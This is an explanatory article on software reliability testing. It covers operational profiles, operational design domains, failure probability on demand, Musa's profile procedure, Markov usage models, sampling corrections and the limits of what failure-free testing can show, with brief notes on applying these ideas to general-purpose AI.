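# Operational profiles and operational design domains: what testing can certify about software, vehicles and general-purpose AI

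## What a reliability test certifies

Software reliability engineering is the discipline of estimating how often a program will fail in use. Its main method is the reliability test, in which assessors run the program on a sample of the inputs that its users will send, count the failures and infer the probability of future failures. Engineers have applied this method to aircraft controls and nuclear plants, including the protection software of the British reactor Sizewell B. Makers of automated vehicles also rely on the operational design domain, a list of the conditions in which a vehicle may drive itself. Researchers now propose applying both to general-purpose AI systems, which are usually built on a large language model and which people use for many tasks that no developer specified.

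Past behaviour is evidence about future behaviour only where future inputs resemble past ones. People use both operational profiles and operational design domains to ensure that resemblance.

### Demands, failures and the operational profile

A demand is one unit of use on which a system succeeds or fails, such as one request to shut a reactor down, one trip or one conversation. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997), a manual for suppliers of the European Space Agency, defines a demand's input broadly enough that the same input always produces the same output. The input therefore includes the program's internal state, the load on the computer and whatever earlier programs left in memory. For control software, it can be a long sequence of readings. If a program reads two variables in each of 100 successive cycles, a single input is 200 values, or one point in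 a 200-dimensional space.

A failure is a departure from the service the system should have delivered, so it can only be defined relative to a specification. In the formal model in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998), a program cannot fail on an input that the specification leaves out, whatever it does with that input.

The oracle is the procedure that decides whether an outcome counts as a failure. It may be a person, a second program or a set of rules, and it makes mistakes, both raising false alarms and passing wrong outputs. An oracle that misses half of all failures and raises no false alarms halves the measured failure rate without improving the system.

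The operational profile is the probability distribution of demands and operating conditions in actual use. Each possible demand *x* has a probability *P(x)*, and the probabilities sum to one. Let *F(x)* equal 1 if the system fails on *x* and 0 if it succeeds. The probability of failure on demand (PFD), meaning the probability that the system fails on the next demand drawn from the profile, is then

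**PFD = Σ P(x) · F(x), summed over all demands x.**

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the sum of the probabilities of all the demands on which the system fails. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, reserves the term for dangerous failures of a safety function, but the arithmetic is the same whichever failures the assessor counts. If successive demands are independent and the system does not change, the probability that it handles *N* demands without failing is (1 − PFD) to the power *N*.

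Flight control software works continuously instead of responding to separate demands, so engineers state its reliability as a failure rate per hour. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) quotes requirements in both forms: at most one failure in 1,000 demands for the Sizewell B protection system, and a failure probability of one in a billion per flight hour for aircraft controls.

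Reliability also does not cover safety or security. Safety is freedom from intolerable harm, and security is protection against threats, including deliberate attack. A system that often fails harmlessly is unreliable but may be safe. An attacker picks inputs regardless of how often ordinary users send them.

### Why a deterministic program has a failure probability

In the formula, *F(x)* is either 0 or 1, because a given program either fails on a given input or does not. A program that fails once on an input will fail on it every time until somebody repairs it. Engineers therefore call software failures "systematic", as opposed to the "random" failures of hardware that wears out. Littlewood considers these terms very misleading because they suggest that software needs no probabilities.

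The mechanism by which a fault, a defect in the program, causes a failure is systematic, but the sequence of failures that a user sees is uncertain. Littlewood and Strigini trace this uncertainty to two sources. Nobody knows which inputs will arrive next, or which of the untried inputs would make the program fail. Testers who knew which inputs would cause failures would repair the program instead of testing it. The first source would remain even if an assessor knew every fault, because nobody controls the order in which sensor readings, weather and customers arrive.

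A PFD therefore depends on both the program and how it is used. For example, an accounting program might receive four kinds of demand and handle them all correctly except refunds in a foreign currency, on which it always fails.

| Demand | Does the program fail? | Share of demands, village shop | Share of demands, exporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic invoice | no | 90% | 20% |
| Foreign invoice | no | 1% | 70% |
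| Domestic refund | no | 8.95% | 2% |
| Foreign refund | yes | 0.05% | 8% |
| **PFD** | | **0.0005** | **0.08** |

The exporter runs the same code as the shop, but its PFD is 160 times the shop's. Over 100 independent demands, the shop has a 95% chance of seeing no failure, while the exporter's chance is about one in 4,000. The shopkeeper's honest recommendation is therefore very little evidence that the program will work reliably for the exporter.

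Test results also depend on the mix of cases tested. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy. Another uses the opposite mix and measures 86%. Germany has roughly four cats for every three dogs, and on pictures in that proportion the classifier would score 90.7%. Both testers counted correctly, but their test profiles, the distributions from which they actually drew their cases, differed from each other and from the country's. Either could have calculated the accuracy for Germany by weighting the two success rates by the country's shares of cats and dogs.

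In the simplest reliability test, the assessor removes the mismatch by drawing demands at random from the operational profile. The assessor runs them, has the oracle judge each outcome, and estimates the PFD as the proportion of failures. Because the sample is finite, the result needs a confidence bound, which is a limit that the true PFD is claimed not to exceed, with the strength of the evidence stated.

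*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026), which applies this vocabulary to chatbots, lists the assumptions behind the inference: the draws are independent, the profile is stable, the configuration stays fixed, the system is properly reset between demands, and the oracle is accurate. More testing narrows the statistical uncertainty, but it does not make any of these assumptions true. If 2,000 observations depend on one another, they may hold far less information than 2,000 independent ones, and the bound will be tighter than the data justify. The test therefore certifies one version of a system, for one profile, under one definition of failure.

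### Looking for faults and measuring reliability

Most software testing aims instead to find faults so that programmers can remove them. This debug testing deliberately favours difficult cases: extreme values, odd combinations, and inputs that force every statement of the program to run at least once. Acceptance testing, which Frankl and colleagues call operational testing, treats the system as if it were already in service and estimates how often failures will occur. Zhao compares debug testing to driving lessons, in which the instructor makes the learner repeat the manoeuvres that go badly, and acceptance testing to the driving exam, which is closer to ordinary driving.

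A failure rate measured on cases chosen for their difficulty cannot stand in for one measured on cases sampled from the operational profile. If a program fails on 50 of 500 cases that an expert chose because they were hard, the 10% failure rate applies only to that selection. Frankl and colleagues state formally that under any selection other than sampling from the profile, the chance of hitting a failure "bears no necessary relation" to the failure probability in use. A tester who knows how much more often the hard cases appear in the test than in use can reweight the outcomes, but knowing this requires the profile.

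Which kind of testing improves a program more is a separate and less settled question. Frankl and colleagues study it with a simple model in which a program has a single failure region, a set of inputs that one repair would fix. An operational test hits the region with probability *q* and a debug test with probability *d*, and programmers repair the region if a test hits it. After *T* tests, the expected PFD is *q*(1 − *q*)^*T* under operational testing and *q*(1 − *d*)^*T* under debug testing. Debug testing gives the lower expected PFD exactly when *d* exceeds *q*, that is, when testers' hunches about where programs break lead them to the region more often than normal use would.

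When a program has several failure regions, the hunches can mislead. Suppose a program has two, one that users hit once in 100 demands and another that they hit once in 10,000. Debug testers hit the rare one with one test in five, but the common one with only one test in 1,000. After 100 tests they have almost certainly found a failure, while operational testers have had only about a 64% chance of finding any. Yet the program still has an expected PFD of about 0.009 after debug testing, compared with 0.004 after operational testing. These numbers are made up, and others would favour debug testing. For very reliable software, according to the paper that presents the model, debug testing may be the only practical way to find more faults to repair, though it cannot demonstrate the reliability it achieves.

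A study published in 1984 by Adams, of IBM, showed that some software faults appear far more often than others. He sorted the known faults in nine large IBM products into eight classes by the average running time before each would appear. In every product, between 31% and 34% of the faults fell into the rarest class, with an average of 60,000 months, or 5,000 years, between appearances. In the most active class the average was 19 months. A thousand installations running in parallel would meet a given fault in the rarest class about once in five years, which is why such faults get reported.

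The table that Littlewood reprints from the study allows a rough calculation of each class's share of the expected failures. For the first of the nine products, the 5,000-year class contains 34.2% of the faults but accounts for less than 1% of the expected failures, while the most active class contains 0.7% of the faults and accounts for about 42%. In Zhao's round-number example, removing 100 faults of the 5,000-year kind prevents 0.02 failures a year, and removing a single fault that appears every five years prevents 0.2. A team that counts faults removed could report the first job as a hundred times the achievement of the second, even though the first prevents only a tenth as many failures.

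A fault count therefore does not measure reliability, and it is doubtful whether the count is even well defined. Frankl and colleagues observe that two debugging teams given the same program may change different lines and so list different faults. An assessor can instead define the size of a fault as the probability that a demand drawn from the profile will trigger it. Size also depends on the user, so the refund fault in the accounting program is tiny in the village shop but large at the exporter's.

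### Which conditions, and how often

All this assumes assessors can find the frequencies. For a reactor they can model the plant, and for a telephone exchange or an office program they can follow a procedure such as the one John Musa published in 1993. The frequencies are harder to find for roads, and the vehicle industry began instead by specifying where a system may operate.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions under which a system's designers intend it to function. This definition comes from J3016, a standard of the engineering society SAE. The British standards body repeats it in its vocabulary entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) and notes that the conditions can concern surroundings, geography, time of day, traffic and road features. Standardland's glossary entry *ODD* gives the example of a driverless vehicle that operates only inside a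 mapped area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes using ODDs for AI systems in general. The natural name for this wider use is operating envelope, meaning the defined set of tasks, inputs, permissions and surroundings in which a system may run.

An ODD is a set of conditions, whereas an operational profile is a probability distribution over demands. The ODD specifies which conditions are included, but not how common they are. If operators enforce the ODD, it determines which demands can have a nonzero probability in the formula, but not what those probabilities are.

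A system's probability of failure on demand (PFD) depends on how often each condition in its domain occurs, which is given by the operational profile. Suppose engineers divide a domain into 1,000 combinations of road, weather and traffic, and a vehicle handles 990 of them but always fails in the other ten. It passes in 99% of conditions, but its PFD could be anything from 0, if those ten combinations never occur, to 1, if no others do. Similarly, two fleets permitted to operate in the same conditions can have very different failure records because one works at noon and the other at dusk. The profile has no effect on the PFD only when a system succeeds everywhere in its domain or fails everywhere.

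Some researchers have therefore tried to combine operational profiles with operational design domains. For automated vehicles, Zhao asks for probabilities over the scenarios inside the domain, because a list of possible scenarios is not enough. Wiesbrock formally describes a domain, using automatic trains as his main case, and assigns a probability of occurrence to each class of situation in it. He also gives an example with pictures of animals. If three in seven of the animals are dogs, and a third of the dogs are black, then one test case in seven should be a black dog. A tester who only covered every combination of species and colour would probably give black dogs the wrong share of the tests.

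One advantage of the domain is that people can enforce it. Guidance from the University of York requires a vehicle to detect when its defined conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state. It also advises further restrictions where developers cannot show sufficient safety within the conditions they first chose. Such a restriction also changes the profile. If a tenth of trips take place at night with a PFD of 0.01, and the rest by day with a PFD of 0.001, the overall PFD is 0.0019. Restricting the vehicle to daytime trips lowers it to 0.001 without changing the software.

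## How an operational profile is built and sampled

The PFD formula requires a probability for every possible demand, but most programs accept too many different demands to list. Littlewood and Strigini point out that if testers could list every demand, they should consider running them all, which would leave nothing to estimate. When they can't list every demand, testers need a shorter description of use from which they can still draw individual test cases.

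### From customers to operations

John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, developed the best-known procedure for writing such a description. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, works from the buyers of a system down to the tasks it performs:

1. The analyst groups customers who will use the system in similar ways. For an office telephone exchange, the customer types might be hospitals, hotels and law firms.
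2. Within each customer type, the analyst groups the users, such as ordinary callers, switchboard attendants and maintenance technicians.
3. The analyst lists the system modes, meaning conditions under which the pattern of use differs, such as normal traffic, overload and maintenance.
4. For each mode, the analyst lists the functions that users need, such as transferring a call.
5. The analyst translates the functions into operations of the actual program and gives each operation a probability of occurrence.

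StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* defines an operation as a major logical task that returns control to the system when complete. Operations are part of the finished software, and one function in the requirements may correspond to several of them.

At each step the analyst estimates shares of use, not numbers of people, since one attendant may handle more calls than a hundred hotel guests. The analyst then multiplies these shares. Suppose that hospitals account for 30% of all use of an exchange, attendants for 15% of the use in hospitals, normal traffic for 90% of the attendants' work, and call transfers for 40% of that. If half of these transfers go to outside lines, this route contributes 0.3 × 0.15 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.0081 to the probability of the operation "transfer to outside line". The analyst adds the contributions of all other customers, users and modes to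 get the operation's total probability.

Musa (1999), in *How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model*, gives a finished profile for Fone Follower, a call-forwarding service he adapted from an AT&T project, changing the name and some details. Subscribers enter the numbers where they expect to be at different times, and the service forwards their voice and fax calls. If nobody answers a voice call, the service tries the subscriber's pager, if there is one, and then voice mail. The last column below shows how many of 1,000 test cases each operation would receive on average.

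| Operation | Probability | Per 1,000 test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Voice call, no pager, answered | 0.18 | 180 |
| Voice call, no pager, not answered | 0.17 | 170 |
| Voice call, pager, answered | 0.17 | 170 |
| Fax call | 0.15 | 150 |
| Voice call, pager, answered after paging | 0.12 | 120 |
| Voice call, pager, not answered after paging | 0.10 | 100 |
| Entry of phone numbers | 0.10 | 100 |
| Audit of part of the number database | 0.009 | 9 |
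| Adding a subscriber | 0.0005 | 0.5 |
| Deleting a subscriber | 0.0005 | 0.5 |
| Recovery from hardware failure | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

Musa accordingly gave fax calls 15% of the test cases. If managers cut testing short to meet a deadline, the operations that people use most will already have had the most tests. But testers who followed the profile alone would need about a million test cases to try recovery from a hardware failure once, so Musa also considered how critical each operation is.

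A test case needs both an operation and values for its variables, such as the length, destination and time of day of a fax call. Testers need the joint distribution of these variables, which specifies how often each combination occurs. Littlewood and Strigini use a program that reads hospital records to show the danger of sampling variables independently. If 45% of the patients are male and 10% of all patients are pregnant, a test generator that draws sex and pregnancy independently will make 4.5% of its patients pregnant men.

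### Modelling the order of events

A list of operations also leaves out their order, which matters in interactive programs. A user of a text editor, for example, cannot undo a change before making one. Poore and Trammell (1999), in *Application of Statistical Science to Testing and Evaluating Software Intensive Systems*, therefore describe use by a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to each other state. They first identify the states and the possible transitions. For the cruise control of a truck, the states might include "off", "on and accelerating" and "on and coasting". They then assign the probabilities, using field data from similar systems if available and otherwise manuals, training programmes and interviews with users.

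To generate a test case, a computer starts in the opening state and picks one transition after another at random until it reaches the final state. The operational profile is the share of steps that a very long random walk through the chain would spend in each state. Analysts can calculate these shares and ask customers whether they look right before anyone writes the program.

When testers know nothing about how the software is used, Poore and Trammell recommend giving all the exits from a state the same probability, which they consider the mathematically neutral choice. This can still produce an unrealistic profile. For example, an editor might have three states: typing, searching and spell-checking. After typing, users type again 80% of the time, search 15% of the time and check spelling 5% of the time. After a search, they return to typing 90% of the time and search again 10% of the time.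 After a spell-check, they always return to typing. In the long run, typing makes up 82% of the steps, searching 14% and spell-checking 4%. With equal probabilities, the shares are 50%, 33% and 17%, so spell-checking gets about four times as much testing as its use warrants. Testers who know a little about use can do better by recording what they know as constraints, for instance that one transition is at least twice as likely as another, and letting an optimisation program fill in the remaining probabilities.

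In a Markov chain the next step depends only on the current state. If earlier events also matter, the analyst has to split a state into several. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a fully depressed brake pedal, which might need one state for when the car is waiting at a traffic light and another for when the driver must slow down quickly. Each split makes the chain larger. Poore and Trammell use the finished chain to estimate how many paths through a system are likely enough to be worth considering. They conclude that some systems are "untestable in any meaningful sense" because they have too many such paths to test on any realistic budget. Designers who find this out early can simplify the specification, for example by letting users switch only between certain tasks.

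### Recorded and simulated inputs

Testers can avoid writing down probabilities if they have a process that produces realistic inputs. For example, when a new control system is to replace an old one in a working plant, they can feed the new system live or recorded sensor readings from the plant. The old system then serves as an oracle, since any difference between the two systems' outputs may indicate a fault.

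Testing with recorded readings works less well when the new system behaves differently from the old one. Different control commands would lead the plant through different conditions, so the new software would meet different readings from those recorded. There may also be too few recordings. If a plant has needed an emergency shutdown only ten times, a tester of its shutdown software has ten realistic test cases. Littlewood and Strigini would still run them as a precaution, but would generate most of the tests another way.

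The usual alternative for control software is to simulate the plant. To test a missile's control software, engineers program the laws of ballistics and rocket combustion and add wind and turbulence drawn from measured distributions. The simulated missile responds to the software's commands, so this method works even for a plant that does not exist yet. The simulation can also act as an oracle, for example by checking whether a temperature stays within its limits. But an engineer who misunderstands the plant may build the same mistake into both the simulator and the software's requirements, and the tests would then never reveal it. A simulator that runs slower than real time can also mislead, because it sends messages less often than the real plant would, and the software may never have to choose between two messages that arrive together.

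Human users are harder to simulate than industrial plants. Testers can record how people use an earlier system, interview experts or recruit a sample of users, but the cost varies greatly. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that computer-game fans would test a game for free, while a sample of senior executives is usually too expensive.

Whichever method they choose, testers can use standard statistical tests to check whether the generated cases match the intended distribution. These tests would catch a faulty random number generator, but not a wrong assumption about how people will use the system. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) reports that a large industrial system's reliability in beta testing differed from what was expected, and attributes the gap to differences between the operational profiles.

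### Testing rare conditions more often

Random sampling can easily miss a rare condition in which a program often fails. Stratified sampling reduces this risk by dividing the possible demands into non-overlapping groups, or strata, and fixing in advance how many test cases to draw from each.

In an example by Littlewood and Strigini, one stratum accounts for 1% of use, and the program fails on 10% of the demands in it and never fails elsewhere. The true probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. If a tester runs 1,000 tests in exact proportion to the profile, ten fall in this stratum. On average the program fails one of the ten, but there is a 35% chance that it fails none and a 26% chance that it fails two or more. The tester could easily conclude that the program never fails, or that it fails twice as often as it really does.

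Now suppose the tester runs 100 tests in the rare stratum and 900 in the common one, and sees ten failures, all in the rare stratum. Dividing ten failures by 1,000 tests would give 0.01, which is ten times too high because of the oversampling. As in the example of the cats and dogs, the tester has to weight each group's result by its share of actual use:

**Estimated PFD = 0.01 × (10/100) + 0.99 × (0/900) = 0.001.**

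The result will still vary from one test campaign to the next, but the standard error, which measures this variation, falls from about 0.00095 with ten tests in the rare stratum to 0.0003 with 100. A tester who kept the original proportions would need 10,000 tests for the same precision.

Importance sampling applies the same correction to individual demands. If a demand *x* has probability *P(x)* in the operational profile and *Q(x)* in the test profile, a failure on it counts as *P(x)/Q(x)* failures. In the example, demands from the rare stratum are ten times as common in the test as in use, so each of the ten failures counts as a tenth, and the estimate is again 1/1,000. The test profile must give some probability to every demand on which the program might fail in use, because weighting cannot correct for demands that the tester never draws.

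Oversampling helps only if the tester has a good idea of where the failures are. Suppose a tester runs 900 of the 1,000 tests on the rare stratum, but the program fails on 1% of demands in the common one. The 100 tests in the common stratum will produce one failure on average, instead of the ten or so expected under proportional sampling. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that it may be best not to bias the profile at all when the software is expected to be highly reliable and will be accepted only if it passes every test.

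Reweighting does not make a rare function important to the probability of failure on demand (PFD). Even if Fone Follower failed at every recovery from a hardware failure, this would add only one in a million to its PFD, however much damage each failure did. When failures of a rare function would be especially serious, testers can set a separate, stricter requirement for it, which determines how many tests it needs.

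### Where one test run ends and the next begins

A test run is a stretch of execution that the oracle can judge as a success or a failure. For a reactor's protection software, a natural choice of run is one demand for a shutdown. For a spacecraft's control system, a run may be a whole mission or one phase of it, because everything the software does during that time is closely connected.

The simplest reliability calculations assume that runs are independent, so that a failure on one run does not change the probability of failure on the next. Littlewood and Strigini list several ways this assumption can be false. A failure may leave corrupted values in memory that cause further failures. An overload that made one run fail may persist into the next. In control software, successive sensor readings are usually close together, so if one set triggers a fault, the next probably will too.

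Testers therefore reset the program's internal state between runs, but the state they reset it to must be realistic. A telephone exchange in service always has calls in progress and billing records in memory, and tests that always started with an empty exchange might never reveal the faults that appear only under load. It may be more practical to run the exchange under realistic traffic for a long time and treat calls that are far apart as independent. Engineers then need evidence that one call does not affect a much later one. For instance, they can check in the design whether the program overwrites a call's data when the call ends.

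Wrongly assuming that runs are independent can badly distort the result. Suppose a program runs in sequences of 100 runs. In one sequence out of 100, it starts in a bad state and fails on every run, and it never fails in the others, so the PFD is 0.01. A tester who made 1,000 independent runs would have about a one in 23,000 chance of seeing no failures, but the chance would be 90% if the runs were made as ten sequences. A tester who treated that clean record as 1,000 independent successes would have far too much confidence in the program.

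The same mistake can make a program look worse than it is. An engineer who knew that the PFD was 0.01 and assumed independence would calculate a 37% chance that a mission of 100 runs would pass without failure. If each mission is one sequence, the true chance is 99%. Littlewood and Strigini recommend choosing longer runs in such cases, so that successive runs are independent in operation. In this example, that means treating each sequence as a single run, which would give the tester only ten results instead of 1,000.

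How testers should count clustered failures depends on the consequences of the failures. If a satellite loses one photograph each time its software fails, every failure counts, but if the first failure would end the mission, only the time until the first failure of a cluster matters.

### Experience in industry

Much of the evidence that testing from a profile is worthwhile comes from AT&T, where Musa worked. *Software reliability-engineered testing* reports that AT&T approved the wider method as a "best current practice" in May 1991, a status that typically requires use on eight to ten projects.

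Musa gave figures for DEFINITY, an AT&T office telephone exchange. According to Littlewood and Strigini's summary, customers reported a tenth as many problems as with the previous major release, maintenance costs also fell to a tenth, and system testing took half as long. Musa found that 20% of the operations made up 90% of use and that 20% of the faults caused 95% of the failures. He argued that testing the most-used operations first had made the system reliable much sooner.

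These figures compare the release with the previous one, so they measure the combined effect of profile-based testing and the other changes AT&T introduced alongside it. They do not show how much of the improvement came from the profile. *A software reliability engineering success story. AT&T's Definity PBX* (Jensen, 1995) describes several quality initiatives that the company completed over five years, including incremental development, in which programmers build a product in small stages.

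Littlewood and Strigini also report a more direct but very small comparison, in which NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center used three development methods on two projects each. The two methods that used statistical testing for acceptance needed about half the testing effort of a traditional method, in which testers worked through a checklist of functions. But the methods also differed in how much testing the developers did themselves, so even this result is only weak evidence about the effect of the profile alone.

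Musa considered building the operational profile the most significant cost of the method and estimated that it takes between one person-week and one person-year. For an average project with ten developers, 100,000 lines of code and a duration of 18 months, he estimated two person-months, or about 1% of the developers' time. The largest project, with 1,000 developers and several large profiles, needed one person full time.

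At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, engineers ran statistical tests on the software of the primary protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency. The tests were an afterthought and were additional to the licensing process, but the licensing authority supported them. Licensing already required the engineers to run the software against a simulated reactor, and the simulator and other test equipment were expensive to build. Once this equipment existed, managing the tests statistically added little to the cost. Statistical testing can therefore be affordable for a critical system when the engineers need a realistic simulator anyway.

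### Many users, many profiles

A reactor protection system serves one plant, but most software has many customers. Whether testers can average the customers' profiles depends on the purpose. A supplier forecasting the total number of failures across all installations can use the average profile, but a regulator licensing one dangerous plant needs that plant's profile.

Testers can often save work by dividing use into modes and measuring the PFD in each. They can then calculate the PFD for a new customer, without new tests, from the share of demands that the customer makes in each mode. This works only if the software is equally reliable in a given mode for every customer. *Implementing operational profiles to measure system reliability* (Juhlin, 1992), another paper from AT&T Bell Laboratories, instead describes how customers have set up the system in one profile and how they use it in another.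 The aim is to reduce the wide variation among customers to a manageable set of test environments.

Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1997 that a single operational profile often makes no sense for software that responds to human users, such as word processors and spreadsheets. Testers can construct an average user and sample from that user's profile, but the profile may not match any real user, and the reliability real users experience may be very different. If the village shop and the exporter were the only customers for the accounting program and made equal numbers of demands, their average profile would give a PFD of about 0.04, which is 80 times the shop's and half the exporter's.

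## How reliable a system can be shown to be by testing alone

Suppose assessors know the right operational profile, draw independent demands from it, judge the results with an oracle that makes no mistakes, and see no failures in many runs. This is the best possible outcome of a reliability test, but it still supports only a limited claim, because a system that fails rarely could also have passed.

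### Counting failure-free demands

A system with a PFD of *p* has a probability of (1 − *p*)^*n* of handling *n* independent demands without failing. To show that the PFD is below a target *p*₀, assessors choose *n* so large that a system at the target or worse would probably have failed at least once. For 95% confidence, such a system must have at most a 5% chance of passing:

**(1 − p₀)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p₀), or roughly 3/p₀.**

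For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Target PFD | Failure-free demands for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

Showing that the PFD is ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. Systems better than the target also often fail the test. One with a PFD of 0.0005, half the target of 1 in 1,000, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 demands without a failure, and one with a tenth of the target PFD still fails about a quarter of the time.

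The 95% means that a bad system would pass the test at most one time in 20. It does not give the probability that this particular system is bad. Calculating that takes Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior (a probability distribution for the assessor's beliefs before the test) and updates it with the results. If the prior treats every PFD between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the two approaches almost agree. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, calculate that 99% confidence in a PFD below 1 in 1,000 then takes 4,602 failure-free demands instead of 4,603. The test plan for the Sizewell B protection software called for 5,000.

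If the program fails, regulators will want the fault repaired before they consider the program again. One proposal was to give the repaired program the same test from the beginning. This gives no credit for earlier successes, but it also ignores the failure, so a supplier who kept resubmitting a program without improving it would eventually pass. Littlewood and Wright instead count every demand since testing began, and require 6,635 in total if one of them failed. A program that fails on its 1,000th demand must then handle 5,635 more without failing, while one that fails on its 4,602nd needs only 2,033 more.

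They prefer to state the requirement as a prediction. Starting from the same uniform prior, a program that has handled *n* demands without failure has a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1) of handling the next *m* without failure. After 4,602 clean demands, the chance of handling another 1,000 without failure is only 82%, even though the assessor has 99% confidence that the PFD is below 1 in 1,000. With this form of the requirement, any failure, however late it occurs, makes the next test longer than the last. Neither rule allows for a repair that makes the program worse, and the paper does not model such repairs.

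*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) objects to the whole calculation because it assumes that the PFD stays constant. Its example is a program with a counter that can go no higher than 65,535, so the program works 65,535 times and fails the next time. By the formula above, those successes would have given 95% confidence in a PFD below about 1 in 22,000. *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022) accepts that the assumption is sometimes wrong but defends it for reactor protection, where successive demands may be a year apart. For programs that carry information over from one run to the next, it cites Littlewood and Strigini's earlier guidance on defining runs and on starting them from realistic internal states.

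### An even chance of lasting as long again

The reliability of flight controls is measured by a failure rate per hour instead of a PFD. If that rate, λ, is constant, the probability of operating for *t* hours without failure is e^(−λt). Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask what an observer who started with no idea of the rate should believe after *t*₀ hours without failure.

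They represent this ignorance by treating all failure rates as equally likely. A clean record of *t*₀ hours then counts against each rate according to how improbable it makes such a record, so high rates lose most of their weight. After scaling to make the total probability 1, the density of belief at each rate λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another *t* hours over all the rates gives

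**P(no failure in the next t hours) = ∫ e^(−λt) · t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t),**

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. If *t* equals *t*₀, the answer is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000, one chance in 11 of running for another 10,000, and about one in a million of running for another billion.

The last figure matters because civil aviation limits catastrophic failures to one per billion hours. The rule excluded software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini see no reason to exempt software where engineers quantify every other risk. They also do not consider the limit excessive. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems. Yet an observer with no other knowledge would need to see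 a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years, to have even odds that the system will run another billion hours without failing.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that their prior is unrealistic, since nobody is as ignorant as it assumes, and try some more informed ones. Suppose an observer wants to conclude, after only 1,000 failure-free hours, that a program has an even chance of running for a million. Under one prior that allows this conclusion, the observer gave the program a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before the test began. The test raised that figure by four percentage points, to 50%, so nearly all of the final confidence came from what the observer believed beforehand.

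### Testing, repairing and testing again

Developers might hope to do better by repairing each fault as it appears. They can use a reliability growth model to estimate, from the times between successive failures, how reliable the program has become. Littlewood and Strigini applied one to test data from a command and control system and compared the mean time to the next failure with the total running time needed to achieve that mean, in the same units.

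| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Test time divided by mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 288.8 | about 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 437.5 | about 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776.3 | about 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054.1 | about 70 |

Between the 40th failure and the 130th, test time grew almost twelvefold while the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. These figures come from one program and one model, though Littlewood and Strigini report consistently seeing the same pattern in their other work. The faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first. Those that remain, like the ones in Adams's IBM data, rarely cause failures, so they take long to find and removing them improves reliability little.

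Butler and Finelli (1993) reached a similar conclusion at NASA's Langley Research Center in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. Running one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average. With ten copies, which they thought was about as many as most budgets for such expensive systems would allow, the first failure would take 114,000 years on average, and with 10,000 copies it would take 114 years.

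Butler and Finelli also used data from six experimental programs to check whether reliability growth could shorten the testing time. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 as programmers removed the first six bugs. Butler and Finelli assumed that this steep improvement would continue indefinitely, but programmers would still have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

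Their argument has an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested on each one quickly, because testers can compress a long service life into a short test. If each test lasts a tenth of a second, testing to the original target takes over a million years for a system that receives ten inputs per second, but 16 months for one that receives one input per day. Butler and Finelli set aside systems with such infrequent inputs because flight controls cannot work so slowly. Reactor protection is closer to the exception because demands for a shutdown are rare, although simulating one takes much longer than a tenth of a second.

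### What 99% confidence leaves open

If testing does not give enough confidence, assessors also have to rely on their own judgment, which experts find hard to express as a complete probability distribution. They may be willing to say they are 99% confident that the PFD is below 0.001, but not how the remaining 1% is distributed. Someone who needs a single number for a plant's safety calculations may then be tempted to use 0.001.

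Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, show how far this could be from the truth. Their method, known as conservative Bayesian inference, accepts the little that the expert is willing to state and assumes the worst about everything else. Here the worst case puts the whole 99% at a PFD of exactly 0.001 and the other 1% at a PFD of 1, meaning a system that fails every time. The probability that the system fails on the next demand is then

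**0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099,**

or about 0.011, which is 11 times the figure in the claim. In general, a doubt of *x* about a bound of *y* gives a worst case of *x* + *y* − *xy*. The doubt usually dominates, and strengthening the bound does nothing to reduce it. An expert who wanted to use 0.001 as a safe figure could get there by being 99.91% confident that the PFD was below 0.0001.

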